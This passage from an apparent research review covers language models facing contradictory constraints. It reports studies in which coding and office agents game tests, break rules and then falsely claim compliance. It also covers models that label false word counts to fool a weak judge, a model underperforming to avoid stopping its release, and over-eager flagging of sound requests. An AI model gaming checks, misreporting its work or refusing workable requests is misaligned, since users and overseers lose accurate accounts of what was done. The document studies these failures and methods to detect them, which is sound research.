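|---|---|---|
| All, on average | 43% → 69% | 39% → 88% |
| Making 24 from given numbers | 81% → 95% | 17% → 99% |
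| Hitori, a number-grid puzzle | 35% → 64% | 7% → 95% |
| AIME mathematics | 68% → 70% | 15% → 40% |
| Zebra logic puzzles, not in training | 2% → 9% | 69% → 87% |
| Sliding-tile puzzles, not in training | 22% → 26% | 0% → 16% |

The model improved most on the types of puzzle it had been trained on. It still missed 60% of the contradictions in the mathematics problems, which are part of a written description, as in the product notice. Only 32 of the unsolvable training problems were of this kind, so more of them might have helped. But larger models also missed most of these contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro detected 21%, and GPT-5.1, with little time to reason, detected 43%.

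Some of the high detection rates may also overstate how well the models recognize unsolvable puzzles. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 2% of the solvable zebra puzzles and marked 69% of the unsolvable ones as unsolvable, which could mean that it called most zebra puzzles unsolvable. After training, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the easy mazes but marked 95% of the blocked ones correctly. A model that answered "unsolvable" for every maze would get similar scores.

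### When two messages set different tasks

Other research trains models to decide which message to obey. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that two existing training sets contained conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

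To fill this gap, they wrote pairs of tasks in which each task is to process the other as text. In one example, the system message, which has priority, tells the model to put the user's message between XML tags. The user's message tells the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The preferred response puts the user's message between the tags unchanged. The rejected response swaps the case of the system message.

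Chen and colleagues used 99 such tasks, each with a Python program to carry it out. They paired every task with every other in both orders, giving 99 × 98 = 9,702 pairs. They removed 158 with empty or identical outputs, which left 9,544. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B with direct preference optimization.

Four tests measured how well the training transferred to other kinds of conflict. The score is a model's performance with a conflicting message divided by its performance without one. If a model follows a formatting rule 80% of the time normally but 40% when a lower-priority message contradicts it, the score is 50%. The average score rose by 34 points for Qwen and 19 for Gemma. Both models improved in all ten categories, which covered formatting rules, access controls, instructions hidden in tool output, and messages in other languages. Average performance on ordinary tasks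 changed by less than two points.

Training on these pairs together with 6,306 examples of older conflict types gave scores 18 and 11 points higher than training on the older examples alone. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, since the combined set was two and a half times as large and Chen and colleagues did not compare it with an equally large set of older examples.

The training shows that artificial text tasks can change behaviour on realistic ones. However, a ranking of messages can't settle a conflict within one user's request, such as the product notice. The older examples include 1,502 conflicts between constraints, which may be the closest existing training data to contradictory text constraints, but these conflicts are also between the system message and the user. The preferred responses in the new pairs also settle the conflict without mentioning it. That is often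 right when a web page contains a hidden instruction, but a model that treated a user's own constraints the same way would drop one without telling the user.

### What may carry over to text constraints

The biggest difference is what the model should do after finding the problem. An unsolvable sum usually has no useful partial answer. For the payphone call, a model can offer at most $4 plus 16 times the missing price per minute, which isn't enough for the caller to work out what to pay. The product notice has several useful partial answers, including five sentences of 10 words. Under SUM's reward, such a draft would score nothing, even with a clear note, while "I don't know" would get full marks. A model trained only on unsolvable problems might therefore detect more conflicts between constraints but stop writing drafts that people could use.

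The ability to detect contradictions may not fully carry over from mathematics to writing either. To solve the four-digit problem, a model has to do the calculations that expose the contradiction, but it can write the product notice without doing any arithmetic. Training on mathematics gives it practice in reporting contradictions it runs into, but not in checking a writing task for them before it starts.

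Direct contradictions should be easier. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how AI agents plan, models handled explicit conflicts between constraints far better than missing information. Models may mostly need to learn to point out such conflicts. Li and Gu's results suggest that models can learn this quickly and apply training in one subject to others. Li and Gu's method would work less well for the product notice unless the model reliably found the conflict when told to check. It would also train the model to repeat any false alarms that the instruction caused.

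Results from GPT-5 give a reason to expect less transfer to tasks unlike those used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. These included coding tasks with obstacles that could not be removed, tasks with broken tools, and requests with something missing. On tasks that resembled the training, GPT-5 was deceptive less often than the earlier model o3, with rates falling from 47% to 17% in coding, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% when an image was missing. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, where the rate of correct abstention rose from 44% to 53%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain all of these changes.

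Training on unanswerable problems will therefore probably make a model more likely to mention conflicts that it can already detect. This training is less likely to help with conflicts that can only be detected by calculation, and it may encourage refusals where a draft would be better. None of these experiments tested the trained models on contradictory text constraints, so a developer who wants a model to write a 50-word notice with an accurate note about the conflict should include examples of such responses in the training data.

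## How often do models claim to have met constraints they broke?

A model that doesn't flag a conflict may also tell the user that its response meets every constraint. Few studies have counted such claims in writing tasks. Studies of coding and office tasks provide better data, and the rates they report vary widely between models.

### Silence, mistakes and knowing falsehoods

Suppose a model answers the product notice prompt with five sentences of 10 words. It could leave the user misinformed about the 12-word minimum in three ways:

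- It says nothing about the constraints, which is silent partial compliance.
- It miscounts and adds "Each sentence has at least 12 words."
- It works out in its reasoning that the notice needs 60 words, then tells the user that the notice meets every requirement.

The ConInstruct rates measure only how often models fail to mention the conflict. The remedy for a false claim depends on its cause. A model that miscounts needs a better way to count before it makes a claim, but if it has already noticed the problem, training has to reward it for reporting what it noticed. The response rarely shows which happened, so researchers have to read the model's reasoning, and some companies release only a summary of it.

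### Why an impossible prompt is a clean test

On an ordinary prompt, someone has to check the response before calling a claim of compliance false, and the check can be wrong. In *Logical AI OS* (Yuan, 2026), an AI auditor reviewed a program that checked constraints in Chinese text. For constraints on structure, such as the number of list items, the auditor upheld only 30 of the 94 violations the program reported. A study that relied on this program would have labelled many true claims of compliance as false.

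An impossible prompt avoids this problem. No notice can meet all four constraints, so the claim "This notice meets all your requirements" is always false. The researcher only has to check whether the model made it.

A narrower claim, such as "The notice has 50 words", may be true, so the words still have to be counted to check it. A false claim on an impossible prompt doesn't show whether the model knew it was false. The rate of false claims on these prompts also doesn't measure how often users would normally encounter them, since most requests can be satisfied. Vasileva's 57 hand-designed impossible prompts would suit this kind of test.

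### Stated and true word counts

No published study seems to have counted how often models falsely claim to have met contradictory text constraints. The most direct measurements are scarce and concern length constraints, on prompts that can mostly be satisfied.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of up to 8,192 words and told them to end with the actual word count, not the requested one. The stated counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the true counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, repeated the number in the prompt. In the main LIFEBench test, this model missed an 8,192-word target by 87% on average, which means it wrote roughly 1,100 words. If its texts were as short when it had to report their length, the count it stated was more than seven times the true count.

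Zhang and colleagues suggest that models either are unaware of how long their text is or report its length deceptively. Their data don't show which, but for long texts, models seem more likely to be guessing from the requested number than deceiving. Training could also encourage models to report false counts if a weak judge accepted them without checking.

Miscounting is a less convincing explanation for short texts. On average, o3-mini missed a 64-word target by 4% and GPT-4o by 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason first, sometimes counted the words in a draft and revised it before answering. A strong model could therefore check the length of a 50-word notice. LIFEBench doesn't show whether models check the length before making an unrequested claim about it, because Zhang and colleagues examined stated counts only on prompts that demanded one.

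Yuan looked for claims that models made without being asked, in 233 responses from two small Qwen models. All the responses were to prompts on which the model's first attempt had failed a check. A program found 29 responses in which the model claimed to have met the required length or stated a count. Twelve of these claims were true, 16 were false and one could not be checked. In one false claim, the model said its response exceeded the required 501 characters, but the text had 438. The models did not say that their text was too short in any of the 233 responses.

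Only 7% of the responses contained a false claim about length, but 57% of the claims that Yuan could check were false. Users of these models would therefore have little reason to believe such a claim when they saw one.

The sample has some weaknesses. Many responses were rewrites that followed a message listing the broken constraints, and that message may have encouraged the models to claim success. Yuan also judged a claim about the length of part of a response against the length required of the whole response.

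In a separate experiment, Yuan told a 7-billion-parameter model which constraints it had broken, then asked it to fix only those and report on each one. The model marked 25 items as fixed, but 18 of them still failed, probably in part because 13 of its 27 responses contained the report but no revised text. Neither study tested a leading model from 2026, so the rate for current models on text is unknown.

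### Tests that contradict the specification

Programming tasks make it easy to build a contradiction and check the result. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave AI agents 20 small Python tasks. Each had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification gave the usual Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, which converts 100 to 212, but a test required 210. The prompt told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed.

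Ozer and Nti gave each of seven models 120 attempts, varying the pressure on the agent and whether the prompt mentioned a human auditor. They counted an attempt as cheating if the agent broke the specification, or the ban on changing tests, in order to pass. They used two other models to judge the reasoning and final report from each cheating attempt. The last three columns of the table cover only those attempts.

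| Model | Cheated (of 120) | Noted the conflict in its reasoning | Explained it clearly in its report | Presented the code as following the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 | 64 |
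| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. They explained the conflict clearly in 30% of those 467 and falsely claimed to have met the constraints in 22% (last column).

At least 88 of these 101 false claims were knowing ones, made after the model's reasoning had noted the conflict. The judges found no sign that the model had recognised the conflict in 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and one of Qwen3.7-Plus's, and some of those 13 attempts may not have ended in a false claim.

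The statement "all tests pass" is harder to classify. Ozer and Nti recorded such statements but give no overall rate for them. They point out that it is true in a narrow sense, because the tests do pass. It misleads readers who assume the code also follows the specification. For the product notice, the equivalent would be "The notice is within your 50-word limit", with no mention of the short sentences.

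Some reports mentioned the problem in words that few readers would understand. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol described the wrong temperature as a "calibration expectation" of the tests. Such wording also makes disclosures hard to count automatically. Ozer and Nti's planned keyword search found 95 disclosures, while the judging models found 259 that were at least partial. The judges' labels also have weaknesses, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges and no person checked this part of the coding.

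Models' reports need to be checked directly, because what a model says it would do may not match what it does. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the improper shortcut in all 200 hypothetical work dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) found a similar mismatch in older models, which promised to follow a stated method but, according to logs of their actions, did not.

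Ozer and Nti then repeated the tasks, adding to the prompt that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. They instructed the agent to leave that test failing and explain the conflict, and stated that such a report was an acceptable outcome. In 280 attempts, none of the seven models cheated, and they reported the conflict 279 times. Under the original prompt, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the matching attempts.

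All seven models were therefore able to report the conflict, and they differed in what they did without guidance. However, the addition both ranked the instructions and asked for the report, and the experiment doesn't show which part mattered. A user could write something similar, such as "If my constraints clash, keep the word limit and tell me," but people who introduce a conflict by accident have no reason to do so.

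### Tests that contradict each other

A year earlier, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered two existing sets of coding tasks for *ImpossibleBench*, SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). In one version of each task, one test contradicted the description. In a second version, two tests required different results for the same case. The second version is closer to a prompt that asks for both exactly five sentences and at least ten.

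GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other, despite instructions in the prompt to stop and explain any flawed test. When it could also hand a task to a person, the rate fell to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. On the LiveCodeBench version, changing only the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

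These are rates of passing tests that no correct solution could pass. Zhong and colleagues did not measure what the models wrote about the result, so the figures can't be converted into rates of false claims. A model could pass both tests and explain the contradiction, or fail them and still report success.

The behaviour persists in newer models. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of SWE-bench tasks altered in a similar way. When the model was asked, before attempting a task, whether the description and tests conflicted, it missed 40% of the conflicts. Some false reports of success on large tasks may therefore be honest mistakes, which was rarely the case on Ozer and Nti's small tasks.

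### Correcting a test may be what the user wants

A developer could object that these studies penalise useful behaviour, since a user may want the agent to correct a wrong test. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 examples of such tests from recent GitHub projects. In their altered SWE-bench tasks, 51 of the 349 changed tests checked behaviour that the description never specified, so an agent could pass them without breaking any stated requirement.

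In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found that agents also cheat more often when tests are wrong. Nine of their 154 programming problems had tests that contradicted the problem or rejected valid answers. Three commercial coding agents cheated in 9 of 27 attempts at these problems, but in only 5 of 435 attempts at the others. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what should count as cheating on many of the nine.

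The objection is a good reason for caution about the cheating rates. Ozer and Nti's original prompt asked for both a correct program and a full set of passing tests without saying which mattered more. An agent might reasonably have put the tests first, although the prompt forbade changing them. The objection applies less to ImpossibleBench because its prompts gave priority to the specification.

That doesn't excuse a false report. An agent can put the tests first and say so. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 attempts, but in 70 of them it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Similarly, 10-word sentences may be the best choice for the product notice, but the model still shouldn't claim they have 12 words.

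### Reports after a broken rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 office scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, in which the task cannot be finished without breaking a rule. For example, a payment may require a signature when nobody is available to sign. The agent can follow the rule only by stopping short of the goal and reporting what it left undone.

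The researchers tested 12 open models, with and without instructions to keep working until the task was complete. A judging model sorted the final reports from 178 violations into five types. All 178 violations came from tasks where the agent broke the rule only when told to keep working.

| Final report | All 12 models (178) | Gemma 4 26B (20) | Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next (20) | Qwen 3.8 27B (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
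| Falsely reports compliance | 60 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Discloses the violation and justifies it | 43 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Discloses the violation | 24 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the reports falsely claimed compliance. In one case, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, then reported that the update was still a draft awaiting approval. Complete omission was rare, perhaps because an agent that must write a final report will usually mention its main action. A chatbot, by contrast, can deliver a product notice without comment.

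Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have met the constraints in 12 of its 20 violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10. With only 10 cases, the true rate for Qwen 3.8 27B could be as high as about one in four. Models that broke more rules tended to disclose fewer of their violations.

In 87 of 98 judged violations of rules from internal documents, the agent wrote the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to explain most of the false reports, although Lee and colleagues do not match each report to the reasoning before it.

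How often a user would see a false report also depends on how often agents break rules. When told to keep working, the models broke rules from documents in 43.6% of runs, but broke the same rules in only 8.5% of runs when the user had stated them in the request. Any draft written for an impossible text prompt breaks at least one constraint, so the more useful figure is the share of violations that end in a false report. No one has yet measured that share for text.

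## Can honest reports of compliance be trained?

A model that broke a constraint may receive a higher reward for claiming to have met it, because a judging model that miscounts will reward the claim. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a method to address this in December 2025. After answering, the model writes a second text, called a confession, which training rewards only for honesty. In OpenAI's tests, the confessions usually identified the instructions a model had broken, even when its answer concealed this. The method works less well when the model hasn't detected its mistake, and it helps a user only if someone requests the confession.

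### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward scores the answer.
2. A system message tells the model to report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It explains whether the answer followed each one, then lists any uncertainties and difficult choices.
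4. A judging model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessments are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. Training applies this score only to the report. An admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model answers the product notice prompt with five sentences of 10 words and adds "This notice meets all your requirements." A good confession would look like this:

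| Requirement | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 sentences | Yes | The notice has five sentences |
| At least 12 words in each sentence | No | Every sentence has 10 words |
| At most 50 words in total | Yes | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| The word "warranty" | Yes | It is in the first sentence |
| A truthful description of the notice (unstated) | No | I claimed that the notice met all the requirements |

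> Uncertainties and conflicts: The three length requirements cannot all be met, because five sentences of 12 words need 60 words. I kept the 50-word limit and shortened the sentences without telling the user.

The note under the table matters because a model could fill in every row correctly without detecting the conflict. A user who read only that the sentences were too short might ask for another attempt, which would fail too.

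Confessions don't discourage the model from breaking constraints, because confessing doesn't reduce the answer's reward. OpenAI presents them as a tool for finding bad behaviour, not preventing it. If a developer penalised answers based on confessions, training would again reward the model for hiding its failures.

### Why honesty should pay

The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking. Faking pays better for the answer. In the confession, denying the fake might also succeed 50% of the time, but an honest admission pays better if the judge accepts it more often than that. The condition for honesty is:

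P(judge accepts an honest admission) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

An admission is easy to check because the judge knows where to look. If the model writes that its first sentence has only 10 words, the judge can count the words in that sentence. To check a claim of full compliance, the judge has to examine every constraint.

Hiding a failure can be better for the model than admitting it when the failure is hard to find and hard to explain. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing a hidden fault, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. Hiding the fault then brings a lower average penalty, and the model may learn to confess only to small faults. OpenAI's researchers have responded that they are exploring heavy penalties for omissions and judges with more computing power. Length constraints are among the easiest cases because a program can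 check them.

### The word-count experiment

OpenAI tested this argument on prompts that set the number of words in each sentence. One prompt was for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. OpenAI deliberately chose a weaker model to judge both the letters and the confessions, which was bad at counting.

During training, the model learned to exploit the judge by writing the required word count after a sentence, whatever its true length. Each wrong label in the chef's letter is a false claim of compliance. The letter opens with "Dear beloved patrons, colleagues, and fellow lovers of food and folly. (12)", which has 11 words. The second sentence has 19 words but is labeled "(18)", and the third has 20 but is labeled "(12)". OpenAI marks the example as translated, so the original counts may have been different, but the model had already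 noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact.

At the start of training, the judge caught about half of the letters with wrong counts, and it caught fewer as the labels spread. Over the same period the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted the failure for nearly 100% of the letters with wrong counts, although the same weak judge was scoring its confessions. In the confession for the chef's letter, the model explained that it had labelled the sentences with 12 or 18 but had not written them to those lengths.

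Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate for letters with correct counts, so the model did not reach 100% by confessing to a failure every time.

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without the reward for confessions, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Learning to add false labels might itself have made the model better at recognising them when asked. OpenAI's researchers expect that confessions would not have improved without the reward, but a researcher at Anthropic expected that they might have.

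A small independent replication asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, for paragraphs of five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not add false labels on its own, so the prompt told it to write each sentence's word count in brackets. It usually wrote the required number instead of the true one. Over 100 training steps, at most 10% of the tested paragraphs had the right counts, but the model's confessions became more honest.

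The confessions stayed honest when a system prompt warned that failed answers would count against the model's score. When the prompt ordered the model always to claim full compliance, honest confessions fell to about 3%. The replication used a program to count the words and score the confessions, so it supports rewarding accurate reports but does not test whether a weak judge is good enough.

### What the training added

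OpenAI's main tests used a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tasks unlike those in training. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a newsletter article about the research, there were 12 evaluations. One required the model to write a script that takes essentially no time to run, which is impossible.

On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all responses, including those that followed every instruction. If so, the share of failures that the model didn't confess is higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in half of its responses, it would have left 8.8% of those failures unconfessed.

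Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, it mainly differed after training by clearly admitting a failed objective more often, instead of saying it was unsure. When it had behaved well, its confessions were mostly right even before training. Confessions got worse on one test, where the model had a reason to answer questions badly because a high score would stop its release. After training, it often admitted that its answers were wrong without giving that reason.

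Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether the training made the model more honest. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and OpenAI found no deliberate omissions in its failed confessions, before or after training. The training may therefore have made its reports more thorough instead of removing lies. OpenAI's researchers agree that blatant lies were rare and that longer confessions could explain some of the improvement. But they point out that the tests used different grading instructions from the training, so the model probably did not just learn one judge's preferences.

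This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a product notice, because a more thorough report would still reveal the short sentences, but it matters more for choosing training data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes self-report fine-tuning, which taught models to admit factual mistakes and also made them more likely to admit hidden objectives. In that research, the models learned to give wrong answers and to admit them at the same time. When the researchers left out the wrong answers, the training had almost no effect, because the models' reports were already honest.

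A developer should therefore look first for prompts on which the model falsely claims compliance. On coding tasks like Ozer and Nti's, there would be much more to correct in Gemini 3.6 Flash than in Kimi K3, which made no false compliance claims on their tasks.

### A separate role for reporting

Confession training changes the model that writes the answers, which could make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model answers.

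It is less clear that giving models a separate channel for honest statements makes their reports more honest. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to respond honestly in ordinary conversations, and average honesty on five unfamiliar tests rose from 27% to 52%. They also trained models to use a marked section of the output reserved for honest statements, but this did no better than the ordinary honesty training followed by a request for an honest answer.

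More recent results are better. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, a separate "observer" role that answers questions about the assistant. The training questions covered what the assistant would do next and what had shaped an earlier response, and the correct answers came from the assistant's actual behaviour.

They measured success with AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random case of misbehaviour than to a random case without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages over five tests were:

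| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| The same training, applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Training a separate observer role worked only 0.03 better than training the assistant directly. It also improved the assistant's own answers to follow-up questions from 0.776 to 0.892, so most of the benefit carried over to ordinary questions from the user.

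The researchers suggest that the observer does well partly because it shares the assistant's weights. Two other models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. However, the outside model that read transcripts scored 0.828 without this training, so the gap may also reflect which models they chose. None of the tests used text constraints. The closest one covered false claims to have run code, which resemble stating a word count without counting.

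### Mistakes the model doesn't know about

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. A model that knowingly adds a false label can admit to it, but one that miscounts its 10-word sentence as 12 words will honestly report 12.

Small counting errors add up across a report, however honest the model is. If a model counts each sentence correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five sentences right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

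In the replication of OpenAI's experiment, most of the false confessions disappeared when models without confession training had to list every word with its position in the sentence before writing the confession. Larger models were also more likely to check their counts without being told to.

A counting tool would be more reliable still. The model could pass the finished notice to a short program and copy the results into its report. The program would have to define a word the way the prompt does. It would only count the words in the draft, so the model would still have to work out that the constraints conflict.

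Teaching a model to comply does not teach it to report either. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompts never mentioned the ban. Before training, 4% of the ingredient lists left out all five, and after it about 90% did. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would avoid, it named even fewer of the banned ones than before:

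| Training | Lists without banned ingredients | Banned ingredients named (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90% | 0.16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 0.07 |

Adding 20 examples that named all five ingredients did not help. This result applies only partly to the product notice, because the notice's constraints are in the prompt, where the model can reread them. Still, it is a reason to train and test reports separately from compliance.

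### What if the user never asks?

A confession requested later does not help a user who has already copied the notice and left. In OpenAI's word-count experiment, the letters still contained the false labels that the confessions admitted to. The user may also be unable to request a confession. OpenAI's researchers have said a deployed model should accept such requests only from system messages, so that nobody can use a fake request to extract restricted information.

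The application could request a confession after every answer and show the user any requirement that the model reports as broken. This would help users who don't know the method exists, but each answer would take longer and cost more. The application could limit both by requesting confessions only for prompts with several constraints.

Asking the assistant in the chat is less dependable without training. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user questioned it, but the observer identified the claim as false.

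Another option is to put the report in the answer itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested whether a form is enough to make a model disclose a problem without being trained to do so. Each of 100 invented logs showed an agent sending a query, then a broader one whose results never came back. The user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had to answer and attach a form with a section for unresolved matters.

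The model mentioned the missing results on the form in 30 cases, and in all 30 it also mentioned them in the answer. In the other 70, it mentioned them in neither place. It declared on 70 of the forms that nothing was unresolved. Someone who had read the answer would therefore have learned nothing more from the form. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it said yes for all 110 logs in the check.

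Adding the instruction "Be honest in your response." worked better than the form. It reduced the number of answers that left out the problem from 73 to 9, although most of the others still relied on the old data. The experiment covers one model and one kind of problem, and Rocchia also developed the tool that the form came from. The experiment suggests that reports within an answer need training or a direct request for honesty, and that a heading for unresolved matters is not enough.

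### Scoring reports with impossible prompts

OpenAI can use confessions with almost any task because its judge does not require a record of whether the model followed the instructions. But the judge can therefore accept a confession that is confidently wrong. Impossible prompts can help catch such errors because any claim of full compliance is known in advance to be false, and verifiers can establish which constraints a particular draft broke.

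The simplest score would be the share of constraints that the model reports correctly. But this has the same problem as ordinary rewards for partial compliance. If a notice has five sentences of 10 words each, a report that it meets all four constraints would still score 0.75, because it is wrong about only one.

A better score treats broken and met constraints separately:

report score = (share of broken constraints reported as broken) × (share of met constraints reported as met)

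For the same notice, the two scores would be:

| Constraints the model reports as broken | Share correct | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sentence length | 1 | 1 |
| Sentence length and word limit | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| All four | 0.25 | 0 |

If a draft breaks no constraints, only the second share applies. On an impossible prompt, the developer can also use the set score for flags to check whether the model names the constraints that conflict. This separates a claim about the draft, such as "I wrote short sentences", from a claim about the prompt, such as "no notice could meet these three requirements".

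As with confessions, the verifiers' score for the notice should also train only the notice, and the report score should train only the report. If a reward model rates the overall quality of the writing, it should be given the notice without the report. Otherwise it might score a confident answer with no admission higher, and the language model would learn to leave the admission out.

Impossible prompts are useful for training honest reports because every draft breaks at least one constraint, so the model always has a failure to report. With satisfiable prompts, the developer would have to wait for the model to fail. But if every failure in the training set comes from an impossible prompt, the model could learn to admit broken constraints only when it notices a conflict, and might still report success after an ordinary miscount. The set also needs satisfiable prompts that the model fails,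 and solvable versions of the impossible prompts that it completes correctly, so that the right report depends on checking the draft.

Experiments on logic problems give some reason to expect that honest reports can be trained. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to decide whether a conclusion followed from given rules. When the reward required a valid proof for either verdict, the models gave the honest verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the problems where the conclusion did not follow. When the reward for an unchecked verdict was too high and a model stopped giving the honest one, a simple classifier could still tell from the model's internal state whether the conclusion followed. A model that makes false compliance claims may likewise still have the information it needs to report honestly.

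Unlike those problems, the product notice requires the model to count its own words before it can report on them. Nobody appears to have trained models to report their compliance when text constraints contradict each other. A first test could compare four versions of the same model, one trained on reports, one given a counting tool, one with both and one with neither. If the tool alone removed most of the false claims, miscounting was the main cause. If the false claims persisted until the model also had the training, the model had been failing to report what it could already check.

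## How can flagging be taught without false alarms?

A model that flags every prompt will catch every conflict, so training a model to flag can also teach it to object to requests it could have met. He et al. saw such objections when they changed only the prompt. They began each prompt with an instruction to look for conflicts and ask the user for clarification if there were any. They tested the instruction on 100 prompts with one conflict each and 100 with none.

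| Model | Asked about the conflict, no instruction | Asked about the conflict, with instruction | Asked needlessly, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

Without the instruction, none of these 2024 models asked a needless question.

In the detection test described earlier, GPT-4o raised only 13 false alarms on the same 100 sound prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised 9. The instruction may have made GPT-4o more likely to object, since the model also caught more real conflicts (96%, up from 85%). That doesn't explain the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caught slightly fewer conflicts (82%, down from 86%) while its false alarms tripled. Perhaps an instruction to ask for clarification also leads models to ask about anything vague, and long requests usually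 contain something vague.

### Why most of these flags would be wrong

Half of the prompts in this test contained a conflict. In ordinary use the share is surely much lower. If we assume it is 2%, then 200 of every 10,000 prompts would contain a conflict, and GPT-4o with the instruction would flag 192 of them. It would also wrongly flag 3,920 (40%) of the other 9,800, so only about 5% of its 4,112 flags would be correct. For the other three models, the figure would be between 4% and 7%.

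In general, if π is the share of prompts that conflict, r the share of conflicts that the model flags and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so f has to fall to πr / (1 − π). With GPT-4o's figures, this is 0.0192 / 0.98, or about 2%. A model with that rate would ask one needless question in 50 sound prompts, compared with GPT-4o's 20. For nine flags in ten to be right, f would have to be about 0.2%.

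| Share of prompts that conflict | GPT-4o's flags that would be right | False alarm rate at which half would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 21% | 11% |

He et al. say conflicts are common in complex prompts but give no rate. A developer could estimate the rate by having people and a solver check a random sample of users' prompts. If 20 out of 1,000 prompts had conflicting constraints, the true rate would probably lie between 1.3% and 3.1%. The developer should break the sample down by number of constraints, because a one-line question has almost nothing that could conflict.

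Tests with equal numbers of feasible and infeasible prompts hide this problem. In He and colleagues' test, 96 of GPT-4o's 136 flags (71%) were right. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning and refusals, also used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and measured the share of refusals that were for unanswerable ones. That share would be much lower if unanswerable questions were rare.

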